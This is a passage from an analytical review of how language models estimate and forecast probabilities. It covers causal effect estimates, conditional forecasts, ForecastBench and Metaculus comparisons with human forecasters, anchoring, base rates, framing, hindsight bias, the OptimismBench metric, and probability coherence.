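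Suppose half of all patients have a mild illness and half a severe one, and severity affects both who takes the drug and who recovers. Among mild cases, 90% recover with the drug and 80% without it. Among severe cases, 50% recover with it and 40% without it. The effect of giving everyone the drug is the average of the differences within each group:

0.5 × (90 − 80) + 0.5 × (50 − 40) = 10 points

Even if a model's causal reasoning is correct and it compares patients of equal severity, it can reach the wrong answer by underestimating how many severe cases recover with the drug. If it estimates that rate at 30%, it computes 0.5 × (90 − 80) + 0.5 × (30 − 40) = 0 and concludes that the drug is useless.

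The argument is valid, but "no guarantee" is a weak claim because it applies to any rates that aren't exactly right. That includes rates from a large, careful survey, and epidemiologists routinely estimate effects from surveys. The size of the errors matters more. In the drug example, an error of 2 points in one rate shifts the effect by only 1 point. Errors can also cancel, so a model that overstates all four recovery rates by 5 points still gets an effect of exactly 10.

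Some causal questions can be answered without knowing any rates. If a pill's colour can't influence recovery, changing the colour has no effect, however many patients recover. Training data also includes the results of many randomised trials, which measure effects directly. A model that has learned from a trial that a drug raised recovery by 10 percentage points can report that effect without estimating how many patients recover in the general population.

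Plečko and colleagues did not test any causal answers, but they present the benchmark as groundwork for doing so. The models' scores are a good reason to distrust an effect that a model has calculated from rates it remembers. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving the model the actual patient records, because the rates then come from the data.

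## Conditional forecasts of future events

A conditional forecast answers a question of the form "if A happens, how likely is B?" *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of how a Democratic win at the next election would affect the chances of a stock market crash. These forecasts help people make decisions by comparing what might follow from each option. But they are hard to check because A may never happen.

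### Scoring a forecast when the condition fails

If A never happens, no outcome can show whether a forecast of P(B|A) was good. Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, have to refund the bets in that case. A researcher can similarly apply the usual Brier penalty when A happens and no penalty when it doesn't. Forecasters still do best by stating their real P(B|A), since only cases where A happened count. But if the condition in each question has a 5% chance, only about one question in 20 will be scored.

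The alternative is to ask for the probability of every combination of A and B. Exactly one of the four combinations will come true, so all four forecasts get a score whatever happens. Here is an invented forecast for an election and the state of the economy a year later:

| | Bad economy | Good economy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats win | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| Republicans win | 10% | 30% | 40% |

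Dividing the joint probabilities gives a 30/60 = 50% chance of a bad economy if the Democrats win and a 10/40 = 25% chance if the Republicans win. If the Democrats win and the economy turns bad, the Brier score averaged over the four combinations is (0.7² + 0.3² + 0.1² + 0.3²)/4 = 0.17. Giving each combination 25% would score 0.1875.

Scores on combinations of A and B are a weak test of P(B|A) when A is unlikely. Suppose A has a 5% chance of happening, and B has a 20% chance if A happens, so there is a 1% chance of both. A forecaster who gives a 3% chance to both and a 2% chance to A without B implies that P(B|A) is 60%. This serious error worsens the expected average score by only 0.0002.

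### Level with the best human forecasters

On ordinary questions about the future, AI systems with research tools were about level with top human forecasters by late 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's continuing test, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting. In July 2026, the Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, so equally accurate forecasters would show a gap at least as large as the one observed 41% of the time by chance. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values of 0.14 to 0.16, which is weaker support for parity.

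The Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it compares humans and current AI systems on different questions and adjusts statistically for difficulty. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that this measures AI against old human forecasts instead of against people forecasting now.

Another problem is that half of the overall score comes from questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and entrants to the main leaderboard receive a recent market forecast with each of these questions. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench by August 2026, human or AI, had reliably beaten the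 market price. In the original 2024 results, copying the market price scored 0.073 on these questions and the superforecasters scored 0.074. A system could therefore match the superforecasters on these questions without any forecasting skill.

Better evidence comes from the forecasting website Metaculus, where professional forecasters and bots compete on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in the summer 2026 contest, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). The lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Metaculus gave the spring result a 95% range from a 4.9-point lead for the professionals to a 2.4-point lead for the bots, so any remaining gap between the teams was probably small. However, four of the ten professionals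 finished above every bot in the summer contest.

An AI also won Metaculus's seasonal cup for the first time, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026). *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) compares such tournaments to exhibition matches, although de Neufville works with an AI forecasting company and has reason to play up its results.

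### Worse on conditional questions

These results may not extend to conditional forecasts. Alexander reports that the Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year before November 2026 and found that they did significantly worse, as if they had partly misunderstood the concept. He gives no numbers and doesn't name the models.

The Institute's closest published figures are older and come from *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which paired up questions and asked 17 models for the probability of each of the four combinations of outcomes. The superforecasters had answered only single questions, so the researchers estimated their forecasts for pairs by multiplying the single-question probabilities, as if the two events were independent. This probably understates how accurately the superforecasters could have forecast the pairs, since events such as a recession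 and a stock market record are clearly linked.

On single questions, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122 and the superforecasters scored 0.096 (lower is better). When pairs of questions were included, the best model was GPT-4o at 0.130, while the superforecasters' score fell to 0.076. Including pairs should lower scores, because most combinations are unlikely and therefore easier to forecast.

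Calculated from the published averages, scores on pairs of questions generated from data series, such as share prices and counts of protests, were about 0.18 for GPT-4o, 0.16 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.08 for the superforecasters. GPT-4o did hardly better than a forecast of 25% for every combination. Its forecasts for single data questions were worse than the superforecasters' (0.161 against 0.118), but not by enough to explain a score more than twice as high on pairs. It would probably have done better by multiplying its own forecasts for the two questions in each pair.

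This fits Alexander's description of a misunderstanding, but models from 2024 may simply have struggled to keep track of so many numbers. Each pair of data questions required 32 probabilities in one answer, four for each of eight dates. Forecasting combinations of outcomes is also not quite the same task as answering an "if" question, and a model's answers to the two can contradict each other.

Prompting models to reason through conditional probabilities can also make their ordinary forecasts less accurate. In one round of experiments, *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tested several prompts on models including GPT-4o, o1-mini and Llama 3.1 405B. Only a superforecaster's prompt based on conditional odds made a statistically significant difference, and it worsened Brier scores by about 0.02.

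A similar prompt in ForecastBench instructs the model to generate two or three related statements, give the odds of the event if each is true, and then give final odds. It doesn't call for estimates of how likely the statements are, or of the odds of the event if they are false. The law of total probability needs both, so a model that follows the prompt may give too much weight to whichever scenarios it generated.

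The people Alexander spoke to at the Institute expected conditional forecasting to improve gradually as models improve. They thought current models were still worse at it than top superforecasters, but would not guess how the models compare with an average smart person. A benchmark that should give a better measure was due within a few months.

### The election and the economy

Even a perfect conditional forecast may not answer a decision maker's question. In the invented forecast above, a bad economy is twice as likely after a Democratic win as after a Republican one. This could be true even if electing Democrats doesn't harm the economy. As Alexander points out, voters may elect Democrats because the economy is already bad under a Republican president, and it may then stay bad.

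The table splits the same forecast into 100 equally likely futures, according to the state of the economy before the election:

| Economy before the election | Democrats win | Bad economy afterwards | Republicans win | Bad economy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 40 | 28 (70%) | 10 | 7 (70%) |
| Strong | 20 | 2 (10%) | 30 | 3 (10%) |
| All futures | 60 | 30 (50%) | 40 | 10 (25%) |

Within each row, the chance of a bad economy is the same whichever party wins. Half of the futures start with a weak economy, so putting either party in office would give a 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40% chance of a bad economy. Statisticians write this causal probability as P(B|do(A)), where "do" means that someone makes A happen rather than just observing it. It is lower than P(B|A), which is 50%.

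The Institute's experts suggested to Alexander that a causal forecast is essentially a combination of conditional forecasts, so an AI could add more variables until the scenarios it compares differ only in the election result. Ten yes/no variables give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 branches, which is far too many for a human forecaster but manageable for software. At least one company already does something like this, though nobody has studied how well it works.

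Adding variables closes the gap only if they account for everything that affects both the election and the later economy, and include no consequences of the election. Suppose a Democratic win would harm the economy by making investors nervous. Comparing only futures in which investors are equally nervous would then hide the harm. Choosing the variables therefore requires causal assumptions, as in the previous section's drug example.

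The branch probabilities also have to be accurate. With 1,024 branches, the average probability is about 0.1%, and a small absolute error in such a number can greatly change the conditional probability calculated from it. A simpler improvement is to ask the question on the eve of the election. The state of the economy is mostly known by then, so the election result provides less information about it.

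### Replaying a strategy game

Researchers can rerun a computer game under different conditions, but they can't rerun an election with a different winner. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilizations found cities, develop technology and fight. A model receives a report on the game at turn 60 and forecasts what will have happened 30 to 210 turns later. To test a causal forecast, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing, play on and compare the forecast with the outcome in the altered game. The change can't be a result of how the game was already going, because the researchers make it themselves.

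In small pilots, Lee and colleagues either switched a civilization to a republic or gave it 500 gold. Telling the models about the change brought their forecasts closer to what happened in the altered game. All nine models improved in both cases. The average improvement was 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

In a separate check, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 with no condition and 0.165 with an empty one, so conditional wording alone did not make its forecasts worse. When the condition was the real switch to a republic, its score was 0.360, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that the model responded to the content of the condition, but it also suggests that the model was very bad at predicting the change's effects.

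These pilots don't yet compare conditional and causal forecasting. That would require ordinary conditional questions, a part the researchers have not released. They plan to score those questions by counting how often events occur together across many games. They also propose replaying each game many times with different random numbers. With only one replay of each version, the effect of a change is mixed with luck. Many replays would show how much the change shifts the probabilities.

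Alexander argues that the differences in difficulty between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts might be similar in Freeciv and the real world. That seems optimistic, because Freeciv's computer players follow fixed rules and the report lists each civilization's treasury, cities and technology. In a real election, many things that affect both the vote and the economy are hard to measure or even identify.

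### What research, scaffolding and repeated runs add

The systems that match top forecasters rely on scaffolding, software that directs a model through several steps. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and filters the results for relevance and date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning to produce the final number.

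By doing research, a model can find facts that it could not have learned in training. De Neufville describes an AI forecaster that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another. But the model also has to make good use of what it finds. In the 2024 ForecastBench results, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet news articles did not improve its score on single questions (0.139 with them and 0.136 without, where lower is better), while giving it the market price improved the score to 0.122.

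Alexander estimated that in November 2026 specialised systems were about six months of progress ahead of general models such as ChatGPT and Claude. Metaculus surveyed 39 bot developers after its fall 2025 contest and concluded that scaffolding makes a much larger difference when everyone uses frontier models.

Combining several runs or models cancels some of their random errors, but not errors they share. The choice of forecasts to average also matters. In the summer 2026 contest, the ten best bots together scored almost as well as the professionals, while Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points per question.

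Good forecasts made with all this help don't show how well a model estimates without it. A system that forecasts next month's inflation can look up this month's figure and what economists expect, while a model that estimates the average weight of an obscure group of patients from memory has neither. ForecastBench also had only yes/no questions as of October 2025, so good scores on it don't show that a model can give a sensible interval for a quantity.

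The Freeciv test is somewhat closer to unaided estimation because the models get a detailed report but can't search for the answers. Among the nine models in the main comparison, GPT-5.1 had the best Brier score, 0.220, which is only slightly better than always answering 50%. The models also ranked differently on yes/no questions than on quantities. When they forecast the size of a treasury 180 to 210 turns ahead, about half of the outcomes fell below their 10th percentile estimates, when only 10% should have. The models had little trouble reading the reports, since they answered questions about turn 60 itself almost perfectly.

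## How wording and context shift the answer

The number a model gives depends on how the question is worded and on what else the prompt contains. If a prompt reports that a national survey found a rate of 12%, the model should move its estimate of that rate towards 12%, but the same shift would be a bias if the 12 came from a random number generator. A test for bias therefore has to compare the shift in the answer with the shift that the information justifies.

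The broadest test on recent models is *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026). Its main experiments used GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at medium reasoning effort, Gemini 3.8 Flash at low and high effort, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, and the small open model Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched off. None of the models could use tools or search the web.

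### Numbers already in the prompt

Anchoring is the pull of a number that someone has just seen on their next estimate. To measure it, Jhang took 50 factual questions and put a wrong number in the prompt, either 1.5 times the true value or the true value divided by 1.5. One version of the prompt attributed the number to an unrelated random-number generator and asked whether the answer was higher or lower. Another attributed the same number to a reliable reference source. The anchoring index compares the gap between the two answers with the gap between the two anchors, using logarithms so that only ratios matter:

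index = [ln(answer after high anchor) − ln(answer after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

Suppose a tower is 100 metres tall, so the anchors are 150 and 67 metres. A model that answers 120 after the high anchor and 100 after the low one has an index of ln(120/100) / ln(150/67) = 0.18/0.81, or about 0.23. The index is 0 for a model that ignores the anchors and 1 for a model that repeats them.

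The last column of the table comes from a preliminary round with ten other questions and no anchors.

| Model | Index, random number | Index, "reliable" source | Answers already known |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 | 0.43 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 0.03 | 0.01 | 80% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 0.04 | 0.22 | 85% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 | −0.02 | 40% |
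| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 | −0.37 | 15% |

The two open models' answers varied so much that their rows show little. Qwen3-8B's index for random numbers, for instance, has a 95% range from −0.2 to 2.2. The other models' estimates hardly moved towards a random number, but those of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 moved almost halfway towards a number with a good source.

Moving halfway toward the source's answer is reasonable for an estimator that trusts the source about as much as its own estimate. It is harder to justify when the model can already answer correctly. If GPT-6.1 Sol had fully followed the source on the one-fifth of questions it could not answer correctly on its own and ignored it on the rest, its index would have been about 0.2. It therefore probably gave up some correct answers because the prompt described a wrong one as reliable.

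### Are stronger models harder to anchor?

Earlier studies disagreed about this. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models, asking, for example, whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords and then how many it has. Its anchoring index, which does not use logarithms, was 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.34 for GPT-4o, 0.48 for GPT-4o mini and 0.62 for Llama 3.2 1B, while people typically score 0.4 to 0.6. The study also tried irrelevant numbers, such as a slot machine stopping on 114 before a question about the weight of a pelican. These clearly affected GPT-4o on 13% of questions and the smallest Qwen model on 61%.

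Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, reached the opposite conclusion. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o questions from a prediction game, with either a high or a low hint. Answers failed to move in the direction of the hint in 11 cases, nine of them from GPT-3.5. In a question about the temperature in Ottawa, the hints were two players' forecasts, which differed by 16°F, and GPT-4o's average answers differed by 15.3°F. When the prompt told GPT-4o to ignore the forecast, the difference was 15.6°F.

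Differences between the hints probably explain most of the disagreement. Another player's forecast or last week's lowest share price is evidence about the answer, so a better model might well use it more consistently, whereas a slot machine's result is not evidence. The recent models in Jhang's test show both patterns. Their index is near zero for random numbers, and for two of them it is high for a trusted source.

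The scoring method also affects how anchored a model appears. Huang and colleagues take the absolute value of each question's index, so an answer that moves away from the anchor still counts as anchoring. This could make small models with erratic answers look more anchored than they are. Lou and Sun count how consistently answers move in the expected direction, which makes erratic models look less anchored.

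How much an anchor shifts a model's answer also depends on what the model knows about the subject. Huang and colleagues chose questions that their models could not already answer. Jhang's 50 questions included 30 of these, but by late 2026 the strongest models knew most answers of this kind. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) compares familiar and unfamiliar subjects for gpt-oss-120b. The model's median anchoring index was 0 on general-knowledge questions and 0.90 to 1.01 on questions about invented quantities, where it nearly repeated the anchor. The index for people is about 0.49.

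Whether a model resists an anchor may depend more on its confidence than on its accuracy. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which confident models resisted anchors even when they were wrong, and unsure models were swayed by them even when they were accurate. An obscure average, such as the weight of patients with three particular conditions, is closer to an invented quantity than to a famous fact, so Jhang's low scores for random numbers may not carry over to it. Reading next-token probabilities instead of stated numbers doesn't avoid the problem. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) found that anchors mostly shifted these probabilities towards the anchor in six open models, though by very different amounts.

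Lou and Sun found one remedy that sometimes worked, which was to show both hints together. GPT-4 then forecast 68.5°F for Ottawa, compared with 68°F when it saw neither. But its forecasts with each hint alone averaged 68°F, so it may simply have picked a number near their midpoint. When both hints were on the same side of its original answer, showing both did not return it to that answer.

### Base rates

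People often neglect base rates, treating the share of cases a test catches as the chance that someone who tests positive has the condition.

Jhang's test of this uses Bayes' rule in the form of odds, which are p/(1 − p):

ln(odds after the test) = ln(odds before the test) + ln(hit rate / false-alarm rate)

A correct answer's log odds therefore rise one for one with those of the base rate. Fitting a straight line through a model's answers at three base rates gives a slope, which should be 1. It is 0 for a model that ignores the base rate. Here is an invented model beside the correct answers for a test with a 90% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate:

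| Base rate | Its log odds | Correct answer | Its log odds | Invented model | Its log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.60 | 8.3% | −2.40 | 30% | −0.85 |
| 10% | −2.20 | 50% | 0 | 60% | 0.41 |
| 30% | −0.85 | 79.4% | 1.35 | 80% | 1.39 |

The best-fitting line through the invented model's answers has a slope of 0.59, so the model gives the base rate about three-fifths of the weight it should. Jhang also reports the average error, because a model that doubled the correct odds in every answer would still have a slope of 1.

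All six setups gave almost perfect answers, with slopes from 1.000 to 1.002. Even Qwen3-8B was off by only 0.02 percentage points on average. Wording the problem as counts out of 10,000 people, which helps humans, made no difference because there was no base-rate neglect to correct.

That result depended on the problem being laid out as a calculation. When Jhang embedded the same kind of problem in a short story, Qwen3-8B's single estimates on the usual 0–100 scale were off by 37 points on average, although gpt-oss-120b still made almost no errors. In a later experiment with Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 26B, Nemotron 3.5 and Spark X2.6, asking for the arithmetic first cut the average error from 5.1 points to 0.8.

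In all these problems, the prompt supplies the base rate. The tired 45-year-old woman who asks about diabetes does not supply one, so the model has to estimate it, and the benchmark by Plečko and colleagues showed that 2025 models did this poorly. For a strong current model, using a wrong base rate is probably a bigger danger than ignoring the base rate.

### Success rates, failure rates and defaults

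A framing effect is a change in the answer when only the description changes. Suppose 60% of applicants are in a group with a 50% success rate, and the other 40% are in a group with a 40% success rate. The overall success rate is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 40% = 46%. A prompt that gives the failure rates instead, 50% and 60%, contains the same information, so a model asked for the success rate should still answer 46%.

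In the later experiment with four models, the answers to the two versions differed by 9.2 points on average, and the difference disappeared when the models worked through the arithmetic first. The average is misleading because Jhang's figures imply that Gemma 4 was off by more than 31 points on these questions and that the other three models made almost no errors. The weakness was therefore specific to Gemma 4, at least on problems with an exact answer.

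Jhang also tested whether labels make an option look better. Jhang described 32 everyday choices, such as insurance add-ons and software settings, and asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash how likely it was that one option was better for the person. Marking an option as the current one or the preselected default moved the models' answers by 1.4 points or less. Advice from an independent adviser who had reviewed the person's circumstances moved them by 50 to 72 points.

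This is the right pattern, because the labels, unlike the adviser, provided no information. But the prompts explicitly described the labels as random. Real forms rarely describe their defaults that way, and a default may reflect what suits most people, so a larger shift toward a default on a real form would not necessarily be a bias.

### Knowing the outcome

Hindsight bias makes an event look more predictable once someone knows that it happened. This matters when people use a model to estimate what was likely before a decision, for example when reviewing a doctor's diagnosis.

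Jhang used 90 short situations, each with two possible outcomes. The models first estimated each outcome's probability without knowing what happened. In separate conversations, Jhang told them that the outcome had occurred and asked them to reconstruct the prediction they would have made without knowing it, with or without an instruction to ignore the outcome. In a last version, Jhang told them the outcome and then repeated the original question. The two middle columns, calculated from Jhang's averages, show how far the reconstructed predictions exceeded the original ones.

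| Model | Shift when told to set the outcome aside | Shift without that instruction | Probability given to an outcome that had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −2 points | +46 points | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −3 | +1 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | −4 | −3 | 76% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | −2 | +9 | 94% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | +50 | 93% |
| Qwen3-8B | −8 | +46 | 94% |

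With the instruction, no model showed ordinary hindsight bias on average, and most overcorrected slightly. The situations come from a public dataset, so the models may have seen them before. Jhang doesn't claim to know why the shifts were negative.

Without the instruction, GPT-6.1 Sol's answers rose by 46 points, while Claude Sonnet 5.5's barely moved. But Claude Sonnet 5.5 also gave only a 75% probability to an event described in the prompt as having already happened, where GPT-6.1 Sol correctly gave 100%. A plausible explanation is that Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini at high effort treat "how likely" as a question about how likely the event was beforehand, while GPT-6.1 Sol treats it as a question about how likely the event is given everything now known. Either reading can be reasonable, so users should state which one they want.

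### Does "optimism" measure optimism?

*OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) asks about 60 uncertain situations, such as a student facing an exam or a shop starting to sell online. Each model gives the probability of success and, in a separate question, the probability of failure. The score is called Skew:

Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

For one student, GPT-5.4 gave a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of failing. The second answer implies an 80% chance of passing, so the Skew is 72 − 80 = −8, which the benchmark counts as pessimistic. GPT-5.4's average Skew over all 60 situations was +10.0.

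Fourteen of the 16 models had a positive average Skew, from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) had negative averages. When a question stated the true rate, Skew was zero, so the models could report a known probability from either side.

Skew can't measure optimism, so it doesn't support Cho and Koshiyama's conclusion that most models are optimistic. It equals P(success) + P(failure) − 100, which stays the same if the two probabilities are swapped. A model scores +10 whether it gives 70% to success and 40% to failure or the reverse. A model that always gives 95% to success and 5% to failure scores zero, even if those estimates are too optimistic.

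The averages for six models, from a smaller pilot, make the problem clear:

| Model | Average P(success) | Average P(failure) | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5.0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 |

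Three of the five supposedly optimistic models gave failure a higher average probability than success. Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge that GPT-5.4-mini's score comes from overstating the probability of both success and failure. Most models overstate the chance of whatever event is named in the question, and the two larger Claude models understate it, which describes the main result better than optimism does. The situations are invented and have no true outcomes, so it is unknown whether any of the models is too optimistic.

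Read this way, the benchmark still shows that a model's answers to "will the student pass?" and "will the student fail?" can imply chances of passing that differ by ten points or more, and that the gap is a stable property of the model. Across 17 models and six languages, Skew had a standard deviation of 7.2 points between models but 1.5 points between languages for the same model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed between −7.7 and −9.1 in all six languages. Some models varied more, such as Mistral Small, which had a Skew of +9.6 in English and +20.1 in Chinese.

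Further training after the initial text-prediction stage can raise or lower skew. Cho and Koshiyama compared base models with their chat versions. The chat version had lower skew in all five Qwen pairs, by 6 to 16 points, and higher skew in all four Llama pairs, by 15 to 41 points. However, two of the Llama base models gave usable answers only about 60% of the time. The comparison does not show which part of the training was responsible.

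A warning about optimism bias lowered GPT-5.4's average estimate by 3.6 points. Cho and Koshiyama treat this drop as about a third of the model's Skew, but the two numbers aren't comparable, because Skew would fall by 7.2 points if the answers to both questions fell by 3.6 each.

Adding one favourable sentence instead of an unfavourable one moved estimates by 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This isn't necessarily a bias, because in one of the favourable sentences the student has already answered several practice questions correctly, which is a good reason to expect a pass.

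### Round numbers and copied numbers

Models also seem to favour certain numbers, though the evidence is mostly incidental. In the study by Orth and colleagues, stated probabilities clustered at a few values. In *OptimismBench*, 2% to 30% of each model's answers were exactly 50, which Cho and Koshiyama treat as refusals to commit. Some favoured numbers are not round, such as the low percentages that models gave for US health conditions in the work of Hobor and colleagues.

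Rounding does little harm to estimates of common things, because a model that rounds a good estimate to the nearest 5% adds an error of at most 2.5 percentage points. But for a disease that affects 1% of people, the same habit produces an answer of 0% or 5%.

Jhang also tested whether models copy numbers from the prompt. Qwen3-8B's answers to the base-rate stories matched one of the story's own percentages 14 times out of 32 on the 0–100 scale. An unfamiliar scale, such as 0 to 13, might prevent this because a copied percentage rarely makes sense on it. In a larger test with four models, the new scale cut literal copying from 31% of responses to 1%, but it made the question harder to answer, and the average error rose by 6.8 points. After conversion back to percentages, the answers fell close to the story's numbers about as often as before, so the new scale had mainly made copying harder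 to see.

### Asking for five estimates instead of one

Averaging several guesses from the same person can improve accuracy, so a natural remedy is to ask a model for five weighted estimates. In Jhang's example, GPT-6.1 Sol was asked how likely it is that Tomasz, a keen birdwatcher, drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. It gave 2%. When asked for five weighted estimates, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with a weighted average of 1.9%.

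The remedy did not work reliably. Jhang planned 45 tests in advance for the main models, covering both the biases and the effect of the new format. Only one effect was clearly large enough to matter by the preset standard, and it was harmful. When gpt-oss-120b already had the outcome, asking for five estimates raised its average error from 7 to 18 points. On the same task, Claude Sonnet 5.5's average error fell from 25 to 21 points.

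The experiment with Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4, Nemotron 3.5 and Spark X2.6 separated the request for several estimates from the request for weights. All figures are in percentage points:

| Request | Error on base-rate problems | Error on framing problems | Gap between framings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.05 | 7.89 | 9.22 |
| Arithmetic first, then one estimate | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates | 7.75 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
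| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 | 4.04 |

Asking for weights raised the three measures by 2.75, 2.05 and 3.88 points. But when Jhang averaged the estimates from the last row with and without the weights, the weighted average was better by less than 0.07 points on every measure. The request for weights must therefore have changed the estimates that the models wrote. Perhaps the models calculated less when they also had to produce weights, but the experiment can't show why.

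Weighted estimates beat a single estimate by 5.8 points on the framing problems, but that gain came entirely from Gemma 4. The other three models did 2.8 points worse on average with weighted estimates.

Jhang asked models for probabilities on questions with three possible answers, exactly one of them true. When the models were required to make the probabilities sum to 100%, their average error was 8.7 points. Letting them answer freely and rescaling afterwards lowered the error to 7.4 points, though it did not clearly improve how often the models ranked the right answer first. Asking about each answer in a separate conversation gave an error of 7.0 points, but this further improvement could be due to chance.

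## Estimates that contradict one another

In a test for *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election. In a separate chat, it gave a 55% chance that the winner would not be a Democrat. The two probabilities should add up to 100% but add up to 105%, so at least one is wrong regardless of who wins.

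Most tests of coherence use one of four rules:

- An event and its opposite must sum to 100%.
- Exclusive options that cover every possibility must sum to 100%.
- "A and B" can't be likelier than A or B alone. The same goes for any event that implies another, so a candidate can't be likelier to win by five points or more than to win by one point or more.
- The same event must get the same probability however the question describes it.

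Breaking any of these rules exposes an estimator to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose that exactly one of two outcomes, A and B, will happen, and a model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. A bettor who treats these as fair prices will pay $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if A happens and $0.50 for a ticket worth $1 if B happens. The tickets cost $1.10 together and return $1, so the bettor loses $0.10 either way. If the probabilities summed to less than 1, the bettor would lose money by selling both tickets instead. Qwen 2.5 32B gave these same two probabilities for the two election questions.

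The size of the guaranteed loss also shows how serious a contradiction is. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) calculates the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar of ticket value. In the example, $2 worth of tickets yields $0.10, or $0.05 per dollar. The paper shows that this number equals the distance from the estimates to the nearest coherent set of probabilities. Here that set is 0.55 and 0.45, each 0.05 away from the original estimate.

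Coherent estimates can still be badly wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

### A pull towards 50%

An early test of coherence came in January 2024 from Zhu and Griffiths, in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two sizes of Llama 2 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather on a random day in England. For each pair, the models estimated the chance of A, of B, of both, of each without the other, and of at least one. Zhu and Griffiths combined the answers into eight identities, which are sums that should equal zero. Two of them are:

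Z1 = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

Z3 = P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B)

All four models gave incoherent answers, though the identities came closer to zero for larger models. The errors followed the same pattern as people's. Identities with equal numbers of plus and minus terms, such as Z1, average close to zero. Those with one extra plus term, such as Z3, average above zero, and those with two extra average about twice as far above it.

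One theory of human judgment, the Bayesian Sampler, explains this pattern. It proposes that people imagine a few cases, count how often the event occurs and blend the result with a prior centered on 50%. If θ is the person's underlying probability, N the number of imagined cases and β the strength of the prior, then

average judgment = (N × θ + β) / (N + 2β)

With N = 10 and β = 1, an underlying probability of 50% for A stays at 50%, 20% for B but not A becomes 25%, and 70% for A or B becomes 67%. Z3, the sum of the first two minus the third, is then 50 + 25 − 67 = 8 points instead of zero. In Z1, the shifts cancel out.

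A rival theory, that people sometimes miscount the imagined cases, predicts the same pattern, and the models' answers aren't enough to tell which theory fits better. Zhu and Griffiths prefer the Bayesian Sampler because some researchers interpret next-word prediction as a form of Bayesian inference, but that is only an analogy. Anything that pulls every answer towards 50% would produce the same averages, and the models were incoherent even at a temperature of zero, which involves almost no random sampling.

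### Separate chats and shared chats

Filbry and colleagues tested newer models on questions from ForecastBench. They used ten scenarios each for opposites, for series of six thresholds and for rewordings. These are some of the contradictions they found when models answered in separate chats:

| Pair of questions | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| China blockades Taiwan by a certain date / does not | 35% / 88% | 15% / 80% | 20% / 90% |
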